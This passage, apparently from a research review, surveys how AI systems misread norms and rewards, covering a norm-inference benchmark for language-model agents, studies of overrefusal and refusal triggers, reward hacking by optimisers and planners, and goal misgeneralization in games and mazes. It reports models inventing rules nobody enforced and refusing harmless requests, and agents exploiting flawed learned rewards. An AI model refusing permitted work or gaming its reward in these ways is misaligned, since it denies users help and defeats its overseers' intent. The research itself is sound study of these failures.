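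Each newcomer spends its 200 steps in a simulated café with scripted agents, at least one of which breaks the norm. It sees everyone's moves and a red cross on each offender. The language models also write a hypothesis about the norm, which they can revise at every step. Li and colleagues then freeze the final hypothesis and test the model in six new episodes per norm: three in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in another layout, such as a bank or a library. They design the tests so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success requires reaching both goals without a violation.

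For comparison, the researchers trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each move. Each DQN was trained on a single norm in the café for a million steps, with a reward of 10 for each goal and a penalty of 20 for each violation. One version processed the map like an image and the other as a list of numbers. The table gives joint success in percent.

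| Newcomer | All norms, café | All norms, new layout | Access norms, café | Access norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 69.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| DQN, map as image | 12.7 | 2.0 | 44.4 | 8.3 |
| DQN, map as list | 8.0 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 100 | 100 |
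| Best human result | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 |

The human figures come from the best performance on each of 25 norms, so they show that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person does. Four smaller open-weight models never exceeded 4% over all norms. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about nine out of ten episodes when told the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

On access norms, the image-based DQN's success rate fell from 44.4% in the café (16 of 36 episodes) to 8.3% elsewhere (3 of 36). A spurious correlate could explain this. The forbidden door is always in the same place in the café, so a network can learn to avoid that place without learning anything about doors, and this fails in a building where the door is somewhere else. But the DQN also had trouble navigating, and the share of goals it reached on access norms fell from 55.6% to 26.4%. Even DQNs trained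 without any penalties reached only 34.3% of their goals in new layouts, compared with 98.3% in the café. The lower success rate on access norms could therefore be due to a misread norm, poor navigation, or both.

Claude Opus 5 dropped much less, from 55.3% to 51.3% over all norms, and did not drop at all on access norms. It expressed its beliefs in words, and a rule such as "do not leave through the left door" applies in any building with a left door. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped by 25 points on access norms but improved from 45.5% to 57.6% on procedural ones. Each setting had only 36 access episodes and 33 procedural ones, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

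Training a model to classify violations did not make it a competent newcomer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether another agent's move would break the norm. On norms it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success stayed at zero. Training it both to judge other agents' moves and to choose permitted moves itself raised joint success to 13.7%.

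### Rules that nobody enforced

Even the stronger models often inferred rules that did not exist. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group, as indicated by shirt colour. It kept this rule from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. Any one of those moves should have refuted the rule, because in NormGym a sanction follows every violation. The model revised the rule only after it was sanctioned for one of its own moves. Its detailed memory covered only the last ten steps, but at about three such moves per step, it would have included about 30 of them at any time.

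The episode fits a general pattern in which the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after those of others, and hardly at all after permitted behaviour. This makes spurious correlates hard to unlearn, because the evidence against a correlate is often behaviour that includes it and meets no objection. For example, a porter who walks past a raised sign into an empty room without a reprimand shows that the sign itself does not prohibit entry, but a robot that learns only from reprimands will miss this.

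Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the individual rules in each model's final beliefs. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43% were spurious (neither part of the norm nor implied by it), and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case, Opus 5 correctly worked out how a queue had to bend but added a required exit route and no-go areas around the queue, the doorways and a display. These additions resemble the false prohibitions of constraint inference. Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, probably because avoiding a few extra squares seldom keeps a newcomer from its goals, so joint success understates this kind of false alarm.

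A model can also infer a false rule from an irrelevant habit without mistaking the habit itself for a rule. When the other agents shared an unsanctioned habit, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its perfect record on only two norms, both of which forbade a door. The other agents had been moving one step and then waiting for one. In one of the two cases, the model attributed the pauses to rules about queueing and right of way and missed the rule about the door.

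### Harmless wording in harmful requests

A language model that refuses harmful requests acts as a violation classifier, where a refusal labels the request a violation. Developers typically train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Its false positives are refusals of harmless requests, which researchers call overrefusal.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace many of these false alarms to harmless wording in the harmful training requests. One example asks for help with a fake testimonial video. Only the deception is harmful, but the training pairs the entire request with a refusal, including "Can you help me" and "create a video". The researchers call such harmless parts refusal triggers, which are spurious correlates in the terms used here.

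To measure the effect, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest. They accepted a cleaned request only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. GPT-4o then rewrote each one in three ways. Level 1 changed only the wording, level 2 could drop one element of the content, and level 3 could drop as many as it liked. The training objective has two parts:

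L = α · L_harmful + (1 − α) · L_harmless

L_harmful is the model's error on harmful requests, which it should refuse, and L_harmless is its error on harmless requests, which it should answer. The table shows the share of harmless requests that two models refused before training and after training with α = 0.2. The Llama 3 model was a version that others had modified to rarely refuse, and the Llama 2 model was trained slightly differently.

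| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned training request | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Rewording alone made almost no difference, but removing content did, so the triggers seem to depend more on what a request is about than on its exact words. Some of the decline for Llama 2 is unrelated to the training, since the original model also refused the level 3 requests least often. With α = 1, the Llama 3 model refused at least 96% of the requests at every level. That result is less informative, because a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost anything.

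### A repair with 248 matched examples

Developers usually try to prevent overrefusal by adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 that they built from the refusal triggers. These 248 examples pair the same harmless wording with an answer, so that the wording no longer predicts a refusal. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

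| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| Koala (general conversation) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard cases | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
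| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples led to far fewer false alarms on every test, even though there were about 90 times fewer examples. In Xue and colleagues' figures, the repaired model refused more harmless requests on all five tests than it had before safety training, and on two of them it still refused more than half. This contradicts their statement that refusals fell below their original level.

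The repair also made the models answer more harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the share that the Llama 3 model answered rose from 1.36% to 7.95%, and the share for a Qwen2.5 model rose from 0.45% to 4.85%. When the researchers trained the Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning instead, the share rose from 8.22% to 25.33%.

Averaged over the tests in the table, the matched examples lowered false alarms by 61 percentage points and raised missed violations by 3.9. If harmless and harmful requests were equally common, using them would be worthwhile unless a missed violation was more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Most users' requests are harmless, which strengthens the case for using them, but some missed violations could be far more than 16 times as bad.

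The similarity of the examples mattered more than their number. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless training data from level 2 or level 3 rewrites, refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56% and 60.34% respectively, about as high as with the 22,000 generic examples. The share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model answered fell to 3.46% and 4.23%.

Triggers probably don't explain all of the overrefusal. The researchers point out that words such as "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous and are common in database queries, but the model trained with generic examples refused 96% of school arithmetic, which has little in common with harmful requests. A general shift towards refusing must have contributed. The researchers also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that can misclassify partial answers.

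The hospital's door signs show how a repair like this can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In the training wards, the sign was up at 475 doorways with an examination and 25 without. Suppose the engineers add 450 more doorways with a raised sign and no examination. A raised sign then indicates an examination only half the time, so the model relies on the sensor there. A lowered sign still goes with an empty room at 475 of 500 doorways, which outweighs even a positive sensor reading. In the new wing, false alarms fall from 250 to 50 per 1,000 doorways, but missed violations rise from 250 to 300. The model still misses all 250 violations where the sign is down, and sensor errors now make it miss another 50 where the sign is up. The engineers would also need to add examinations with the sign down. Xue and colleagues also added only permitted cases, which may explain part of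 the drawback they found.

### Tying refusals to a single word

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the responses in the training data instead of the requests. A typical response to a harmful request begins with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied whether the responses to the harmful requests contained the stock refusal, the reason or both.

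When trained on both parts, Llama 3.1 8B properly answered 39% of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. When trained on the reason alone, it answered 71%. One model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while its counterpart trained on the reason alone gave instructions. Training on the reason alone left the share of harmful requests answered at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

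To test whether models learn to associate the stock refusal with particular words, Kim and Kim chose five keywords and trained a separate model for each. All five models were trained on the same 256 harmful requests, and every response gave a reason. In each model's training data, only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing its keyword also began with the stock refusal. The table shows the share of harmless questions the models answered, with 50 questions per keyword. The third column averages the four models whose stock refusals were paired with a different keyword.

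| Word in the harmless question | No stock refusals | Stock refusals with another keyword | Stock refusals with this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both include any general effect of the stock refusal. That effect can be large. For "money", the share of harmless questions answered dropped by 24 points, but 18 of those points also appeared when the refusals accompanied other words in training. For every keyword, the share answered was lower when the refusals had accompanied that word than when they had accompanied others, by 6 to 16.5 points. With 50 questions per word, a 6-point difference is three questions and could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern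 because all five words changed in the same direction.

This is stronger causal evidence than the earlier comparison of cleaned requests, because the harmful requests were the same for every model and only the placement of one sentence changed. Other experiments suggest that the uniformity of the response also matters. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason cut the share of XSTest questions answered from 71% to 44%, although the phrase is not a refusal. When Kim and Kim used 15 different refusals, the model answered 55%, compared with 39% when they used a single stock sentence. Models seem to link a fixed response to a superficial cue more easily than they link varied responses to one.

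Reasons that named the harmful act, such as counterfeiting money, led to answers to 80% of the XSTest questions, compared with 66% for reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior". They also let slightly more harmful requests through: 4% and 5% on the two tests, compared with 3% and 2%. A hospital could similarly record in the label that a robot was reprimanded for interrupting an examination. If a nurse just sounds a buzzer when the robot enters, the training data doesn't show whether the sign or the examination was the reason.

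## What an agent does when it optimises a misread norm

A wrong score does harm only when an agent acts on it. An agent that maximises task reward minus λ times the predicted violation acts on every score, and the damage depends on λ and on how much task reward the agent would lose by choosing an alternative.

### One weight for every doorway

Suppose the hospital sets λ to 20, and the robot loses 5 points for going round a room. The robot then enters whenever the predicted violation is below 5/20 = 0.25. Its norm model combines the sign and the sensor in the way that predicts best on the training wards. The table shows what happens in the new wing, with each row covering 250 of every 1,000 doorways.

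| Sign | Sensor | Predicted violation | Predicted penalty | Robot's choice | True risk | Penalty at the true risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Positive | 0.987 | 19.7 | Detour | 0.8 | 16 | Detour |
| Up | Negative | 0.826 | 16.5 | Detour | 0.2 | 4 | Enter |
| Down | Positive | 0.174 | 3.5 | Enter | 0.8 | 16 | Detour |
| Down | Negative | 0.013 | 0.3 | Enter | 0.2 | 4 | Enter |

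The robot gets both middle rows wrong. Per 1,000 doorways, it makes 500 detours and interrupts 250 examinations, although its predictions imply only about 47 interruptions. If the true penalty for each interruption is 20 points, the robot loses 7,500 points in total. A robot with no norm model that always took the detour would lose only 5,000.

Adjusting λ cannot correct both choices. The robot would enter when the sign is up and the sensor is negative only if λ were below 5/0.826 = 6.05, and it would take the detour when the sign is down and the sensor is positive only if λ were above 5/0.174 = 28.75. Changing the detour cost would scale both limits by the same factor, so they would still conflict. The model ranks the safer doorway as the riskier one, and multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change their order. For the same reason, no threshold on the score can correct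 both choices.

| λ | Robot takes the detour when | Detours | Violations | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.07 | Never | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 5.07 to 6.05 | Sign up and sensor positive | 250 | 300 | 7,250 |
| 6.05 to 28.75 | Sign up | 500 | 250 | 7,500 |
| 28.75 to 385 | Sign up or sensor positive | 750 | 50 | 4,750 |
| Above 385 | Always | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Any, with correct predictions and a threshold of 0.25 | Sensor positive | 500 | 100 | 4,500 |

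A higher λ still helps. With λ just above 28.75, the robot loses almost as little as one with correct predictions, but 300 of its 750 detours are unnecessary, compared with 100 of 500. A hospital that suspects its norm model is wrong might reasonably accept the extra unnecessary detours.

### When optimisation finds the errors

The robot can also cause a distribution shift in the old wards by using the unsigned connecting doors that the porters never used, even though the sign is still right at 95% of doorways there.

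Suppose every room there has a connecting door with no sign, the robot loses 1 extra point by going to that door, and the norm model treats a missing sign as a lowered one. When the sign on the front door is up, the predicted penalty for entering by the front is at least 16.5 points, and the detour loses the robot 5. Using the connecting door loses it at most 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, so it goes in that way. When the sign is down, the robot loses fewer points by using the front door.

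The robot therefore uses the connecting doors at the rooms where an examination is most likely. Per 1,000 rooms, it interrupts all 500 examinations, 475 through connecting doors and 25 through front doors. Without the connecting doors, it would have interrupted 25. A test on new recordings of the porters would still show 95% accuracy.

An optimiser favours situations where the model underestimates the violation, so it meets these errors more often than an agent that chooses its routes regardless of the score. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that optimising a learned reward always causes a distribution shift of this kind, so a test set cannot show that the reward is safe to optimise.

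### Accurate rewards and failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this effect systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They define reward misidentification as occurring when a learned reward predicts held-out labels well but an agent that optimises it behaves poorly. It differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the training reward is correct.

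They learned their rewards with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. The score r(τ) of a behaviour τ is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and the probability that a person prefers τ_B to τ_A is

P(τ_B ≻ τ_A) = exp(r(τ_B)) / (exp(r(τ_A)) + exp(r(τ_B)))

A lead of 2 points, for example, means a preference probability of 88%. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(preferred behaviour ≻ other behaviour)

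over all the labelled pairs, and any feature that separates good recordings from bad ones can reduce it.

The three main tasks were simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to train an expert. They made recordings of varying quality by replacing between none and all of the expert's actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label the better recording in each pair, which gave 52,326 labels from 324 recordings. An agent then trained for a million steps on the reward learned from these labels.

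| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned score of the first agent | Learned score of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the first agent scored higher on the learned reward than the agent that could do the task. A failure of reinforcement learning to optimise that reward therefore can't explain why the first agent couldn't do the task.

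In Feeding, the learned reward gave the robot a higher score for moving the spoon past the patient's mouth and even behind the head. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the mouth is at position 0, with points 20 cm in front of it at −20 and 20 cm behind it at +20. In front of the mouth, a larger number means a closer spoon, so "increase the position" and "reduce the distance" predict the same preferences. Behind the mouth, a larger number means a more distant spoon, so the two rules predict opposite preferences, and the learned reward matched the first. The spurious correlate here is a misuse of a relevant feature, so removing irrelevant inputs would not have helped.

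The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. High speed had been slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, and the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. That weight had little effect on the score at ordinary speeds, but the agent could earn a very high score by spinning much faster than anything in the recordings.

More data gave mixed results. In Feeding, success rose from 0.057 with 780 comparisons to 0.603 with 52,326. In Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Misidentification isn't inevitable. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on a simulated robot's forward speed, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets ranked the policies roughly correctly.

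### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues then varied the learner's inputs. In Reacher, the agent's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, that they left in. Removing irrelevant inputs also helped in Itch Scratching, but not enough for the agent to learn to scratch.

Small amounts of label noise also did serious harm. The researchers simulated people who chose at random between similar behaviours, gave too little weight to early steps, skipped pairs of bad behaviours, or mislabelled one pair in ten. Random choices between similar behaviours made fewer than 3% of labels wrong. The model trained on these labels matched or exceeded the test accuracy of one trained on perfect labels, but the agent performed far worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with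 98.5%.

Hiding a cause of the reward from the reward model had the largest effect. In Feeding, the true reward depends on where the food goes. When the reward model could not observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed the reward model, not the agent's ability to do the task. The 97.3% success rate is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so success rates are only comparable within each experiment.

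The reward model for scratching had all the necessary measurements but could not learn to combine them, even from the largest dataset. A proper scratch requires contact at a new spot near the target, with limited force. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. A norm such as "do not interrupt an examination" may be hard to learn for the same reason if the model receives only raw positions and movements.

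### Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

The researchers examined the learned rewards with three tools, one of which was a saliency map. It shows how much the reward would change at each time step if one input changed slightly. In the Feeding task, the map showed a nearly constant positive response to the spoon's position. A correct reward's response would have turned negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth.

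The second tool was EPIC distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to compare two rewards without training an agent. EPIC first removes potential shaping, which changes a reward's numbers but not which behaviour is best:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here γ discounts later rewards, and S, A and S′ are randomly drawn situations and actions. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

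D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

In the table, Tien and colleagues measure the distance between learned rewards and the true one, first on the reward model's training data and then on the states an agent reached while optimising that model. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

| Learned reward | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on the agent's states |
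|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network looks slightly better on the training data, where its distance corresponds to a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation is zero on the agent's states. The rewards learned from perfect and noisy labels also swap ranks, though the differences are small. Hiding the food is the exception, because the distance was already large on the training data and would have given a warning.

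Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the agent's loss, but only under a condition on the coverage distribution. If R is the true reward and R̂ the learned one, the best policy for R̂ loses at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where K is at least the ratio between how often the best policies make a transition and how often it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the robot makes 10% of its moves through connecting doors, and those moves are one in a million in the coverage data, K is at least 100,000 and the bound is useless. If they never occur there, there is no bound.

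*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are unreliable. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no bound on worst-case loss when the comparison includes non-optimal policies. EPIC also needs a true reward to compare with, which a hospital does not have.

The third tool was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The researchers estimated it by training a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the reward model's training data from the agent's behaviour. Hiding the food in Feeding raised the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7, and one kind of label noise raised it to 13.2. The measure did not always track the problem, since removing the distractors in Feeding also raised it, to 7.0.

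### Penalising departures from the training data

Tien and colleagues found that penalising the agent for leaving the data on which its reward was trained made performance even worse. They subtracted a multiple of the estimated KL divergence from the learned reward, and none of the weights they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. They estimated the divergence with a discriminator that they had trained in advance and kept fixed, which gave the agent a second learned function whose errors it could exploit.

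Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later made such a penalty work by retraining the discriminator alongside the agent. They start from a base policy, such as the porters' behaviour, under which the available reward R̃ has a correlation of r with the true reward. Their objective is

J(π, R̃) − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where J is the average reward under the new policy π, σ is the standard deviation of R̃ under the base policy, and μ records how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 over what the new policy does. If the robot spends 20% of its time somewhere the porters spent 1%, the ratio is 20. KL divergence would use its logarithm, which is only 3.0, so the χ² penalty discourages rare situations much more strongly.

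In a simulation of insulin treatment, the available reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. An agent that optimised it without a penalty had a true reward of −599 (in thousands), compared with −72.6 for the base policy. The penalty raised this to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. Using KL divergence with the same retraining gave −48.9, so the retraining probably matters more than the choice of divergence. In a pandemic simulation, the penalty improved the true reward only from −12.3 to −11.2, while training on the true reward achieved −2.7. The reported results are for the best penalty weight, and finding that weight requires knowing the true reward.

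For the hospital robot, this penalty would be infinite at the connecting doors, which the porters never used. It would also be infinite at a harmless linen store they never visited, so it repeats the false prohibitions of constraint inference. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead optimise for the worst true reward that has a correlation of r with the available reward. Their agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case, but in their derivation too, the correlation does not constrain the true reward where the base policy never goes, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

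### Harder search and the wrong drawer

An agent can exploit a misread reward without any further training. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied robots that plan by search. At each step, the robot makes 256 random variations of a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations, scores them with a learned reward and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A temperature setting controls how much more, and harder search means giving the best scores more weight. The table shows the true return from opening a drawer, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

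| Planner | 500 simulated labels | 300 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no search | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) |
| Gentle search | 707 (18 of 20) | 851 (20 of 20) |
| Hard search | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |

Of the rewards Bakshi and Bose trained, the one learned from human labels was the most accurate, at 97% of held-out comparisons, but it led to the worst behaviour. They traced this to 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs correctly, the agent opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs under hard search. When they used only the pairs the person had decided, it never opened the drawer, even though those labels were all correct. A planner chooses between very similar plans, so it needs the comparisons that people find hardest.

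Search can also help, as in a window-opening task where it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. Whether it helps or harms depends on how well the reward ranks the planner's own proposals, which held-out accuracy did not predict. The drawer reward trained on 500 simulated labels was right on 88% of held-out comparisons, but its correlation with the true return on the planner's proposals was 0.07.

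When Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 labels on the planner's own behaviour, hard search reached 834 instead of 504. Tien and colleagues had similarly added comparisons from the latest agent in each of 50 rounds, but the agent still performed poorly. The two studies differ in tasks and training methods, and it is unclear which difference matters most. Ackermann and colleagues improved language models without new labels by retraining the reward model on its old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model was more likely to produce.

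An agent's success rate can rise even when it is optimising a misread instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle of several drawers, using a reward model that scores camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures stayed about the same.

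Their explanation also predicts which mistakes will spread. Under mild optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the behaviour it can replace. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Most attempts had failed with little movement and scored very low, so both kinds of drawer opening replaced some of them. This happened even though the reward model scored the mistake slightly below success on average. On a physical robot, the trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training. A hospital that counted only completed deliveries could see the same pattern, with deliveries and interrupted examinations increasing together.

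### Reward confusion in a fixed set of recordings

If the robot cannot safely try things out, the hospital has to learn from existing recordings. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks for this case. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the recordings show the agent walking straight to the goal and stopping, calm water looks like the aim, although the agent could calm the water by standing still anywhere. In the other three, the goal usually has a particular position or colour during training but not in the test.

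The proposed remedy, IMPEC, chooses which recordings people compare. Its reward model keeps a range of plausible values for each network weight, and the method picks the recording whose rank would most reduce that uncertainty. People's answers then place the recording in a sorted list. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the method adds the comparison of A with C without asking anyone. Sorting 30 recordings this way takes at most 119 comparisons and yields 435 ordered pairs.

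With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, though every method did poorly on one of them. In a task with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning. Each average covered only five runs, and the improvement was clearly significant on just one task. In a larger test, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, as did 6 of 25 runs of the ordinary method (p = 0.08). The ordinary method needed about ten times as many comparisons to become equally consistent.

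IMPEC depends on reliable answers, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and create many false comparisons. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low. The method also cannot help if no recording shows calm water away from the goal.

Asking people for their reasons can supply some of the missing information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer a robot that handled the larger of two cubes. In the training data for the task of picking up a cube, the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly, but only 54% after the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model was mostly choosing by colour.

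ReCouPLe adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the numerical representation of a behaviour into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. Training makes the matching part explain the preference, and one version also pushes the remainders of the two behaviours towards the same score. When the researchers trained this version on two tasks with opposite colour patterns, it was 82% accurate on the swapped picking task, compared with 60% for an ordinary model trained on both tasks. Doubling the comparisons per task from 1,000 to 2,000 raised its accuracy to 91%, while the ordinary model improved only slightly. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was 78%. A program generated all the reasons, and they were always correct, whereas people's reasons may not be.

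## When the reward is right but the learned goal is wrong

An agent can come to rely on a spurious correlate even when its reward is correct. Suppose the hospital trains its robot using reports from a nurse at every doorway instead of a norm model. The nurses report every interrupted examination and nothing else, so every penalty is deserved. The robot loses 20 points per interruption and 5 per detour. In the training wards, it loses 3,000 points per 1,000 doorways if it follows the signs and 4,500 if it follows the sensor, so it learns to follow the signs. In the new wing, following the signs loses 7,500 points, while following the sensor would still lose 4,500.

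Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations and distinguished it from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Goal misgeneralization can lead to much worse outcomes because the agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal, whereas an incapable agent can only cause accidents.

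The agent's score on its own training reward distinguishes this problem from a faulty norm model. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on that reward, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward, as in reward misidentification, scores well on it. If the nurse followed the robot into the new wing, she would report 250 interruptions per 1,000 doorways, but a norm model that relied on the signs would assign those same entries a low penalty.

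*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training. The hospital robot meets this condition because its sensor works as well in the new wing as before. Under the extended definition, a system only has to behave as though it had a goal; it need not represent one internally.

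It can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward without knowing how people gave feedback. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have learned to give informative answers to everything, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice, which would make the reward faulty. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is correct.

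### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

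Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement reduced it further. Varying the layout and obstacles had not prevented the problem because the coin was still always at the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. When they made the coin invisible, the original agent scored nearly the same, so most of the coins it collected must have been in its path by chance. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. The training data only had to separate the coin from the end wall often enough, without covering every position.

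Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse through a maze to find cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. After training, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

In a second maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. Unlike in the other cases, the reward doesn't establish which choice is right. The researchers call the result misgeneralization only by assuming that the designers wanted lines.

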